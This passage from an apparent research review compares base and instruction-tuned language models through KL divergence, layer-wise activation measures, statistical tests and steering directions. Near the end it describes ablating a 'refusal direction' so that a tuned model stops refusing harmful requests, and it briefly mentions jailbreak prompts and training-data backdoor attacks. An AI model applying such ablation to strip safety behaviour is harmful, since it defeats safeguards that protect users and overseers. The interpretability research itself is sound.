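Measurements from real models also show that the size of a change alone reveals little about what kind of change it is. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and it aims to preserve the model's behaviour. Yet Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation shifted outputs by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, slightly more than the 0.40 for fine-tuning, which aims to change behaviour. To learn more about quantisation, they had to use vectors that listed how much the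 probability of each of 10,000 texts had changed. Within a model family, these vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for eight Llama 2 models and 0.91 for seven Llama 3 models, compared with 0.67 for models picked regardless of family.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base 24 times, each time towards a different trait, such as caring about humans or acquiring resources. For each version, it averaged the change in activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. All 24 average changes had a component along one shared direction, about 52% as long as the whole change. This shared component resembles the constant shift that the uniform reading requires, at least on neutral prompts. But that leaves a component at right angles to it about 85% as long as the whole change, so most of each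 change was specific to the trait, or at least to the version.

After removing the shared direction, the study found that the directions for traits with opposite behaviour were no further apart than those for randomly chosen pairs of traits ($p = 0.68$). This may be because neutral prompts give the model little occasion to show either trait. If so, a comparison also needs prompts that call for the behaviour.

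Average difference vectors can still reveal much about what tuning taught a model. The forum post *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* averages the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original at each of the first few token positions, then decodes the averages into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the decoded words included "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". A KL divergence for the same positions would have given only a number, which wouldn't have shown that the tuning was about baking.

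The depth of a peak can be just as uninformative. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identified 200 neurons for each of three tasks: refusing, naming capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the last three of the 16 layers contained between 82% and 87% of the neurons for every task, and the three profiles were similar. The base model's neurons were also concentrated in the late layers, but its sets included only 8.5% to 19.5% of the tuned model's neurons, depending on the task. So a late peak occurs even for grammar, which the model learned before instruction tuning, and it can persist when most of the neurons that form it change.

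### Averages and unequal divergences

An average can make a selective change look general. If one group has 90 prompts with a divergence of 0.1 nats and 10 with a divergence of 5 nats, its average is 0.59 nats, the same as that of a group in which all 100 prompts have a divergence of 0.59 nats. In the first group, tuning may have had almost no effect except on the ten prompts that triggered a refusal. The medians, 0.1 and 0.59 nats, would show the difference, as would a plot of the individual values.

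*TuCo* (2025) measures, for each prompt, what share of the model's internal computation comes from fine-tuning. The share was smaller for jailbreak prompts and for prompts in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. An average over a mixed set of prompts would have blurred these differences. But the score measures only the size of fine-tuning's contribution, so prompts with equal scores may have received quite different contributions.

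Averaging the vectors instead of the divergences has a different risk, because opposite changes cancel. If tuning moves the activations for half the prompts by 2 along the refusal direction and those for the other half by −2, the average change is zero. A researcher who compared only group averages would find no effect, even though tuning had made the model refuse far more on some prompts and far less on others.

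Unequal divergences don't prove that tuning was selective either. In the earlier refusal example, a uniform shift in log-odds gave an output divergence of about 1.0 nat for the email request and 0.014 nats for the recipe, because the base model's refusal probabilities for the two prompts were different.

The same ambiguity affects a common way of checking safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and compares the trained model $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ with its base model at each position $k$ of an answer:

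$$\overline{KL}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and $D_k$ is the set of examples in the average. The divergence stayed high throughout the answers on a safety dataset and very low on a general one. This is good evidence that training changed the output more on safety prompts, well past the opening words. It doesn't show whether the underlying change was selective, or more general but with a greater effect where the base model was already undecided.

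A change in confidence alone can also raise the divergence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons in the final layer that move the output towards or away from how often each token appears in ordinary text. In Pythia 1B, switching them off changed the distance between the model's output and those frequencies about as much as switching off the neurons that work through normalisation. If tuning adjusted such neurons, outputs could shift on every prompt by amounts that depend on the model's confidence and are unrelated to refusing or flattering. To guard against this, Zhou compared only token positions where the base and tuned models' final predictions were similarly confident.

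### When a test finds no difference

The argument for a uniform change also relies on finding no significant difference between groups, which may only mean that the groups were too small. Researchers usually measure such a difference as a standardised effect, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With 50 prompts per group, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is about 0.56 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with the same reliability takes about 175 prompts per group.

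To support a claim that two groups are the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would still count as negligible. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside that margin. The table gives approximate figures for both tests, in standard deviations.

| Prompts per group | Effect that an ordinary test detects 80% of the time | Smallest margin that an equivalence test could meet |
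|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 175 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The last column assumes an observed difference of exactly zero, which is the best case. With 50 prompts per group, even identical averages would not be enough to establish equivalence within 0.3 standard deviations. A study would need about 190 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero.

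The choice of test also matters when researchers compare whole vectors, because a test along one direction can miss a real difference. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared activations for answers that people preferred with activations for answers they rejected. A test along the single direction of greatest variation found a significant difference in eight of nine settings. In the full space, the group averages were between 2.63 and 3.75 standard deviations apart in all nine.

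Differences measured across many dimensions can also look large by chance, because small random differences add up across coordinates. If two samples of 250 vectors come from the same distribution, with 1,000 independent coordinates, the distance between their averages will typically be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of a single coordinate. The usual convention for single measurements counts anything above 0.8 standard deviations as large. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the group labels many times and checking how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. The preference study ran this test with 250 answers per class, using a measure that compares the two full sets of vectors.

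That study also found the separation in models that had only been pretrained. Tuning increased the distance between the groups by up to 40%. This increase is the relevant quantity for a claim about tuning, since the groups would have differed without tuning.

### Other reasons for a difference

Base and tuned models usually receive different input, because only the tuned model has a chat template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduced this problem for Llama-3.1-8B by giving both versions the same wording and adding the template only for the tuned model. Any remaining difference could still come from the template. Removing it from the tuned model as well would make the inputs identical, but that model wasn't trained to work without it. Running the tuned model with and without the template, as Zhou did, at least shows how much of a result depends on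 it.

The same wording can affect the two models differently. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) paraphrased prompts for eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and measured how far this shifted the part of the representation closest to the prediction. The standardised effect reached 0.26 in base models but never exceeded 0.063 in tuned ones. If harmful requests tend to be blunter than harmless ones, that difference in phrasing will therefore shift the base model's activations more than the tuned model's. The difference between the models will then vary between the groups, even if tuning had no particular effect on harmful content.

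Researchers often measure activations at a prompt's last token, so if one group of prompts ends in question marks and another in full stops, punctuation could account for much of the difference between them. In a small model trained on children's stories, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* measured how much deleting single tokens changed the model's continuations. Deleting the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." gave a divergence of 14.80, almost twice the 7.65 for deleting "Tom".

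Prompt length matters most when a study averages over all token positions. Suppose each of five template tokens has a divergence of 3 nats and every other token has 0.2. With the template included, the average is 1.13 nats for a ten-token request and 0.33 nats for a 100-token request. Tuning would appear to affect short requests more than three times as much as long ones, even though the divergence for each type of token is the same in both.

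A few outlier tokens can have a similar effect. In many models, the vector at the first position is far longer than the others, and the differences measured there are far larger too. If that position contributes a difference of 500 units and 99 other positions contribute 5 each, the average is almost 10, twice the typical value. Leaving out the first position or reporting the median avoids this.

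Activation vectors also tend to get longer with depth. A 5% change is 1 unit for a vector of length 20 and 10 units for a vector of length 200. If the fitted Gaussians have unit covariance, the corresponding divergences are 0.5 and 50 nats, so the same relative change produces a peak at the deeper layer. Dividing the change by the length of the base model's vector, or by the usual spread at that layer, makes the layers more comparable. The logit lens removes length through normalisation, but it therefore ignores changes in length.

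A second model can show how much of a group difference comes from the prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to recognise prompts that would derail its answers. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a model with about a billion parameters whose answers never derailed, because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous and both models represented that ambiguity. Only the remaining gap of 14 points could reflect something specific to the larger model, and according to the study, part of that gap may come from the larger model representing the same prompts in more detail.

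### What the final layer inherits

Because the residual stream accumulates, the difference between the two models after layer $\ell$ includes the difference that was there before it:

$$\Delta_\ell = \Delta_{\ell-1} + \big(a_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - a_\ell^{\text{base}}\big) + \big(m_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - m_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)$$

If each of 32 layers adds one unit in the same direction, the difference is 32 units at the last layer and smaller everywhere else, although no layer contributed more than another. If the contributions are all at right angles to one another, the difference still peaks at the last layer, at about 5.7 units. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found roughly this pattern after training a model with direct preference optimisation to avoid toxic text, with small changes to the weights spread over all layers. The paper suggests that this may be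 because such training penalises moving too far from the original model. It contrasts the result with earlier fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which had concentrated changes in late layers.

Subtracting $\Delta_{\ell-1}$ leaves what layer $\ell$ added, but this too depends on earlier layers. Even if tuning left the weights of layer 32 untouched, the layer would produce a different output in the tuned model because it receives a different upstream state. To isolate the effect of the layer's own weights, a researcher has to feed the same upstream state to both versions of the layer:

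$$\delta_\ell(h) = f_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(h) - f_\ell^{\text{base}}(h)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the whole layer and $h$ is the states at all positions, because attention also uses earlier tokens. The result may depend on whether $h$ comes from the base or the tuned model, so both are worth trying.

### A design that could test for a uniform change

A better test would begin with paired prompts, such as "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "How do I get into my sister's email account with her?" The two should match as closely as possible in length, wording, punctuation and template, and differ in whether the tuned model ought to refuse. For each pair $i$, the researcher then compares the change that tuning made to the harmful prompt with the change it made to the harmless one:

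$$s_i = u^\top\big(\Delta_L(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \Delta_L(x_i^{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

The vector $u$ is a direction that represents the behaviour, and it gives the measurement a sign, which KL divergence lacks. For example, the forum post *Comparing representation vectors between Llama 2 base and chat* finds such a direction by running the model on multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, once with the answer that fits the behaviour and once with the other answer, and averaging the difference between the activations. The questions used to find $u$ should not be among the test prompts, to avoid a circular result.

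At the final layer, the unembedding provides a more direct measure. The logit for "I" minus the logit for "Sure" gives the log-odds of "I" against "Sure", and the change in this value from the base to the tuned model is easy to compute for each prompt. This measure also accounts for normalisation, and its equivalence margin has a practical meaning. With a margin of 0.5, the factor by which tuning multiplies the odds of a refusal can be at most 1.65 times as large for one member of a pair as for the other.

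Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. If the changes within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, about 40 pairs give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.3 standard deviations. Two unrelated groups would need about 190 prompts each for the same chance. A researcher should repeat the test for flattery and format, each with its own direction, because equal changes along the refusal direction don't show that changes along the others are equal. The researcher could then use a permutation test on the full difference vectors to look for selective changes that none of the chosen directions capture.

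An intervention is still necessary, because a direction can distinguish two groups of prompts without affecting the answer. Demystifying optimized prompts found that, within single models, probes could easily tell machine-optimised prompts from natural ones by their activations, although the two kinds led to similar outputs. Xu found something comparable when adding a vector for a rhetorical device to the base version of Gemma-2-9B. This changed the output by a KL divergence of no more than 0.018 at any layer.

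To test whether the change is uniform, a researcher can add the average $\Delta_L$ from neutral prompts to the base model's final layer on every prompt, with a random vector of the same length as a control. If adding the average brings the refusal log-odds for both prompts in each pair within the margin of the tuned model's, a constant shift is enough to explain the first token of the answer. If it also raises refusals of the harmless prompts, or raises refusals of the harmful ones less than tuning does, the part of the change that the average leaves out matters. The researcher can then add the average change for harmful prompts to those prompts alone and see whether the refusals return.

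Even if tuning changes the final layer uniformly, it could still affect the two requests differently at layer 16, with the difference disappearing by layer 32. The same paired measurements therefore have to cover the earlier layers, with an intervention wherever the effects on the two requests differ.

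## Layer-by-layer comparisons of base and tuned models

Most published comparisons are simpler than this paired test. Researchers run a base model and its tuned version on the same texts, measure how much the activations differ at each layer, and plot the result against depth. These studies mainly provide evidence about whether the difference is largest at the final layer, and only a few compare different kinds of prompt.

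Researchers first saw fine-tuning change later layers more than earlier ones in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) cites a 2020 study by Merchant and colleagues, who tracked BERT's activations during fine-tuning. Billa notes that researchers have tested the pattern almost exclusively on models of the same family. In 2024, Zheng Zhao, Ziser and Cohen compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models on more than 60 language tasks, looking for the depth at which general representations give way to task-specific ones.

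### A late difference in models from 1B to 32B parameters

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because each offers a version tuned only on example dialogues. Most other developers add preference training, whose effects would have been mixed with those of the dialogue tuning. The team ran the models on texts from seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming, encyclopaedia articles and toxic statements. For each text, they averaged the activations over all tokens to get one vector per layer.

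They then compared the two models' vectors in three ways. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the base and the tuned vector for the same text. Mean shift is the distance between the two models' average vectors, $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_b \rVert$. The third measure is CKA, which Blackwell also used. After subtracting each model's average vector, it multiplies every text's vector with every other's to fill a table of similarities $\tilde K$, and compares the two tables:

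$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b \tilde K_t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_t^2)}}$$

A value of 1 means that both models arrange the texts identically. The three measures respond differently to the same change:

| Change at a layer | CKA | Cosine similarity | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector added to every activation | stays at 1 | usually falls | equals the vector's length |
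| All activations rotated together | stays at 1 | usually falls | usually rises |
| All activations lengthened by the same factor | stays at 1 | stays at 1 | usually rises |
| Different texts moved in different directions | usually falls | usually falls | can stay at 0 |

In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and tuned models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 for most of the network but rose steeply in the last five layers, to more than 12. A constant shift would have left CKA at 1, so tuning must have done more than add a constant shift at the final layer. But 0.94 is high, so the tuned model kept most of the base model's arrangement of the texts.

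The jump in mean shift is weak evidence that tuning added a large shared vector near the output. Such a vector would produce the jump, but a mean shift of 12 could also arise if half the texts moved by 24 and the rest did not move. Larger activations near the output may also inflate the figure. The largest singular value of the activation matrix, a measure of its overall scale, rose steeply in the last fifth of the layers in both the base and the tuned models.

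The last layers behave differently from earlier ones even without tuning. Zhao and colleagues predicted the next token directly from each layer's output. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, OLMo2-32B's accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, rose above 60% within the last 14, and then fell to 52% at the very end. In the same region, the activations of both the base and tuned versions occupied fewer directions, and the two versions' curves stayed close together. These curves describe each model separately, as does Zhou's convergence gap. The two models therefore differ most in the layers where each converts its internal state into a word choice.

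To see whether the weights followed the same pattern, the team fine-tuned the models on another dataset and measured how much each layer's attention matrices changed. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in early layers and just over 0.10 in the last one. Layers whose weights changed more also had lower cosine similarity ($r = -0.79$). This measurement leaves out the feed-forward networks, which hold a large share of a layer's weights, and it does not divide the change by the size of the original weights.

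### Changing most and mattering most

A layer can change a lot without contributing much to what the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues first tested this by swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. Replacing the first or last fifth of the layers in the base version of OLMo2-13B with tuned layers lowered its MMLU accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, while replacing the middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report a similar pattern in other models and on other benchmarks, but these effects are tiny, since a difference of 0.003 is three answers in 1,000.

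Their second experiment gave much larger effects. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They divided each OLMo2 model into five equal segments, trained these matrices in only some of the segments, and kept the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the settings the paper discusses.

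| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle setting | An edge segment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19% | – | 13.5% (last fifth) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% (second fifth) | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% (middle three fifths) | 22% (first fifth) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% (second and third fifths) | 25% (first fifth) |

The paper's abstract gives the largest gain over standard LoRA as 10.2%, while the scores for the 7B model differ by 9.5 percentage points. The segments' positions are also slightly uncertain, because the paper describes the first as the bottom of the network but calls the second "upper-middle". The three-point gains for the larger models are less certain than the 7B model's. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so three points would be less than two standard errors if the two sets of answers were independent.

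Dividing OLMo2-13B more finely, into ten segments, gave the same result on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy was 45.0% after training the first segment, 47.7% after training the fifth and 38.2% after training the last. Training middle segments also disturbed the model's earlier abilities least, judging by how well it still predicted the text of two other benchmarks.

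All of this is compatible with activations differing most in the late layers, because those layers receive the changed output of earlier ones. Even if a team trained only the second fifth of a network, the largest difference could appear at the final layer.

The LoRA results show where additional training most improved two particular tasks, not where the released instruction-tuned models keep their ability to refuse or to follow a format. Solving a mathematics problem takes several steps of calculation, so it may depend more on the middle layers than choosing the opening words of a refusal does.

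Billa tested the link between change and importance more directly by placing LoRA matrices in the layers that had changed most during earlier fine-tuning. Control runs placed them in the same number of randomly chosen layers, with the same number of trainable parameters. In Mamba, a state-space model (an alternative to the transformer), the most-changed layers worked better in five of six comparisons. In BERT, they worked better for only one of three training objectives. When BERT was trained to fill in missing words, the final loss was 2.440 with the most-changed layers and 2.305 with random ones (lower is better). Spreading the matrices over all layers usually beat both, unlike in the OLMo2 experiment. The best layers to train evidently depend on the task and the model, and the amount a layer changes does not reliably predict them.

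### Whether the late change depends on the prompt

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* tests web text and instructions separately, whereas the comparisons so far pool their texts. It finds that base and tuned Gemma-2-9B stay alike on web text but diverge in the late layers on instructions. The study measured similarity by counting shared neighbours. For each text, it took the activation at the last token in each model and found the ten other texts whose activations were closest in angle. It then calculated what share of those ten neighbours the two models had in common. With the 2,048 web texts used in the main experiments, two unrelated lists would share about 0.5% of their neighbours by chance.

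On web text, corresponding layers of the base and tuned models shared many neighbours all the way to the output. On IFEval, a set of requests with checkable conditions such as a minimum length, they shared far fewer in the later layers. This difference is the most direct observational evidence here that the late change depends on the input. A constant shift would not easily produce it, because adding one vector to every activation leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged. The shift can alter the angles that this measure uses, but it would have to alter them far more for instructions than for web text.

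Another possible explanation is that instructions from a single benchmark resemble one another more than random web pages do. If their activations lie close together, even a small change can replace one near neighbour with another. A change of equal size would then reduce the overlap more for the instructions than for the web pages.

The two sets also differ in what the models predict at the last token. After a news excerpt, both models predict the next word of the article. After a request, the base model may predict more of the request, while the tuned model predicts the first word of an answer. The models' late layers should therefore differ more on requests, regardless of topic.

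The study suggests that late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers parse the input, which both models need to do. It also mentions that the developers may have trained only the later layers. Either way, the result distinguishes web text from instructions, but it doesn't distinguish between behaviours, since the email request and the cake recipe are both instructions. If tuning made one identical change for every instruction and none for news text, the study could have found the same neighbour counts.

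*TuCo* makes a similar comparison in nine tuned models, with a score for each prompt. Let $\delta_\ell$ again be the difference between the two versions of a layer on the same upstream state, here taken from the running tuned model, and let $b_\ell$ be what the base version would add to the residual stream. At the last token, the Tuning Contribution is

$$\mathrm{TuCo}(x) = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_\ell \delta_\ell \big\rVert_1}{\big\lVert \sum_\ell b_\ell \big\rVert_1 + \big\lVert \sum_\ell \delta_\ell \big\rVert_1}$$

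where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score runs from 0, when fine-tuning adds nothing overall, to 1.

The study scored 97-token excerpts from 1,000 web pages and conversations from a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. In eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had an 89% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen web excerpt. In the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, the chance was 63%, where 50% would mean no difference.

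So fine-tuning's share of the computation varies with the input in most of these models. The score adds up all layers, so it can't show whether the variation arises in early or late ones. It is also a ratio, so if the base layers add less on conversations, conversations would score higher even if fine-tuning added the same amount on both kinds of text.

### Why the peak is late

Layers near the output may change more partly because they often receive larger gradients. The gradient is a correction signal that the training algorithm computes from the error at the output and passes backwards through the network. Zhao and colleagues suggest larger gradients as the reason for the late weight changes in OLMo2. Billa tested this explanation in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but the set also included Mamba and a recurrent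 network.

Each run compared activations on 290 texts before and after fine-tuning, at seven depths. The main measure was the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after centring both sets of vectors, scaling them to the same overall size, and rotating one onto the other as closely as possible. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 1.41. Like CKA, it ignores any constant shift, so any rise towards the output must come from another kind of change. Billa fitted a straight line to the seven distances and summarised the profile by the line's slope, which is positive when the change grows towards the output.

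Under various forms of ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs and −0.03 in the other. The pattern also held in the larger models. But the final layer's share of the total change across the seven depths varied widely. Measured by CKA, it was 98% in GPT-2, 56% in CodeGen, 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base.

Where the change appears also depends on the measure. In OPT-125m, CKA showed essentially all the change at the final layer. But in an ordinary run on next-token prediction, the Procrustes distance nine tenths of the way through the layers was 0.075, more than a quarter of the final value of 0.278.

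To test the role of update size, Billa then made every layer take steps of the same relative size. After each training step, the program rescaled each layer's update so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert} = 0.001$$

while keeping the update's direction. If the late profile came only from larger updates near the output, it should disappear. These are the slopes for next-token prediction, the objective closest to supervised instruction tuning:

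| Model | Design of each layer | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

In a sequential layer, the feed-forward network receives the stream after attention has added to it, while in a parallel layer both receive the same stream and their outputs are added together. Among the small models, the late profile persisted with equal steps more often in sequential designs than in parallel ones, but the opposite was true of the larger OPT and Pythia models. With only two sizes per family, the effect of scale remains unclear.

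In five of the six models, then, larger updates near the output cannot fully explain the late profile. They may explain most of it in Pythia-160m, though the profile's shape changed greatly despite the slope of zero. With equal steps, the distance was 0.373 at the shallowest depth, peaked at 0.956 two fifths of the way through the network and fell to 0.479 at the end. Changes in the middle of a network can therefore shrink before the output.

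Contrastive objectives, however, which train a model to give similar vectors to different versions of the same text, kept the slope positive with equal steps in only two of eight cases among the small models that predict text from left to right. Billa attributes this to the control. These objectives produce almost no gradient in the early layers, and rescaling turns that weak gradient into full-sized steps that are mostly noise. The slope's collapse in these cases is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training.

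Billa takes a slope that remains when the weight updates are equal in size as a sign of structure within the model, not just gradient size. The slope could also come from accumulation, because differences can still add up in the residual stream when the updates are equal.

None of the 240 runs used instruction tuning or preference training, and the equal-step tests only covered models up to 1.4 billion parameters. In eight of the nine models in the main analysis, the slope tended to be steeper for training objectives whose gradients at the last layer were less like those of pretraining. Supervised tuning changes the text but still trains the model to predict the next token, while preference training also changes the objective. If the pattern holds for preference training, the late profile could be steeper than the OLMo2 comparison found, but this is untested.

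### Layers prone to change before any tuning

Some layers may be especially open to change before fine-tuning starts. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked for such layers in five already instruction-tuned models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used CKA to compare each layer with its neighbours in the same model. A low value means the representation changes quickly from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it changed quickly between layers 8 and 14 of 32, and little after layer 15.

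The team then fine-tuned each model further on five datasets, including general instructions and school mathematics. In each fine-tuned model, they restored one group of neighbouring layers at a time to its earlier weights and measured the loss on test data. A high loss meant the model needed the changes in those layers. The ranking of layers by this loss was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87.

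The two measurements largely agreed. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss after restoring it was between −0.84 and −0.88, depending on the dataset. Restoring a layer therefore tended to do the most damage where the representation changed quickly from one layer to the next. Across all five models, the correlations ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger through the training data, by up to 40%.

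This is further evidence that the layers where activations differ most need not be the ones that new training relies on most. But a layer's position alone could explain part of the result. In a 32-layer model, the output of layer 10 feeds into 22 later layers, while the output of layer 30 feeds into only two. Restoring layer 10 can therefore disrupt much more of the computation, even if training changed both layers equally.

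The result may not apply to instruction tuning itself, because the strong correlations came from models that developers had already turned into assistants. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. Before instruction tuning, knowing where the representation changes quickly does little to predict which layers later training will need.

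### The unembedding and the output

Tuning could also act after the final layer by changing the unembedding matrix. Miyashita compared this matrix in base and tuned models without running them. Miyashita used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by strength, each associated with certain tokens. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens most associated with it and scored how similar their rows in the matrix were. A score of 1 means that the rows all point the same way.

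In Gemma-2-2B, tuning left the lists unchanged and changed the scores by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions that had favoured only brackets and punctuation came to favour Turkish, Korean and English words. The score for one such direction fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

The Qwen result may exaggerate the change. After the first direction, the strengths in its matrix decline slowly, from 22.9 for the second to 14.3 for the twentieth. When directions have nearly equal strengths, a small change to the matrix can mix them or alter their order, and the lists of tokens then look very different. One could measure how much tuning changed the matrix by subtracting the base matrix from the tuned one and comparing the size of the difference with the size of the base matrix.

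The Gemma result covers only 30 of 2,304 directions. But if the rest are equally stable, changes to the unembedding cannot explain why tuning affects refusals and recipes differently in that model.

The effect of fine-tuning on the output itself is moderate beside other differences between models. Kishino and colleagues estimated KL divergences from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. Their median for fine-tuning, 0.40 bits per byte, falls between these other values:

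| Models compared | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| The same 410M model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version (median) | 0.40 |
| Two random models of the same type (median) | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type (median) | 2.2 |

At roughly four bytes per token, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token. That is a considerable change for ordinary text, which contains few requests to refuse or answer. The 66 pairs cover fine-tuning in general, so the figure for instruction tuning alone could be higher or lower.

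The estimate also leaves out one kind of uniform change. Before comparing two models, Kishino and colleagues subtracted each model's average log-probability over all the texts, so the estimate would have been zero if fine-tuning had made every text less likely by the same factor. The 0.40 therefore reflects how unevenly fine-tuning changed the probabilities across texts. As in the refusal example, this unevenness doesn't rule out a constant shift in the final vector.

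## Comparisons of features and directions inside the two models

Because KL divergence has no direction, researchers who want to compare behaviours look for a direction in the activations that goes with each one. The usual method takes two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

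If a direction is the difference between two average activations at some layer, adding the same vector $v$ to every activation there doesn't change it, because $v$ cancels out. So if the direction differs between the base and tuned models on the same inputs, tuning must have done more than add a constant vector at that layer.

### Knowledge and truthfulness

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their instruction-tuned versions and with a version of each tuned only on example dialogues. It examines factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence.

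To find where the models store facts, the team used patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. They first ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and on a false statement with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." Four examples at the start of the prompt showed the model that it should answer TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the false statement again, replacing a single activation at one layer and one token position with its counterpart from the true statement. The more this raised $\log\,[P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE})]$, the more that activation contributed to the model's judgement.

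Repeating this for every layer and position produced a map of where the knowledge is stored. In both base and tuned models, the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token. On seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and fully tuned Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher. One of the seven sets came from the data used to tune the dialogue-only versions, so the result isn't limited to facts absent from the tuning data. The correlations may overstate the maps' similarity, because the team first set all scores in the lower half of the range to zero. Individual scores still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

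Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but activations patched in the other direction often failed. The tuned model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, and has also developed some that the base model can't use.

Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction for each model by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, at layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers. The directions were very similar in the base, dialogue-tuned and fully tuned models. The team then used them as probes, computing each direction from five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth. The base model's direction classified the fully tuned model's activations between 2.3 percentage points less accurately and 3.8 points more accurately than the tuned model's own direction did.

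Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction in the fully tuned Llama also moved answers between TRUE and FALSE, with an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, where 1 is a complete reversal. The tuned model's own direction had an effect of 0.62 to 0.88. This result is consistent with a constant shift, but it would also occur if tuning had not changed how the model represents truth.

### The refusal direction

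Du and colleagues found the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective candidate. To make a model refuse harmless requests, they added the direction at the layer it came from. To stop it refusing harmful ones, they removed the direction from the activations at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

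where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The table shows how often each tuned model's answer opened with a refusal phrase, using 100 test prompts of each kind for Llama.

| Tuned model | Harmful: unchanged / own direction removed / base direction removed | Harmless: unchanged / own direction added / base direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fully tuned | 98% / 1% / 95% | 0% / 100% / 8% |
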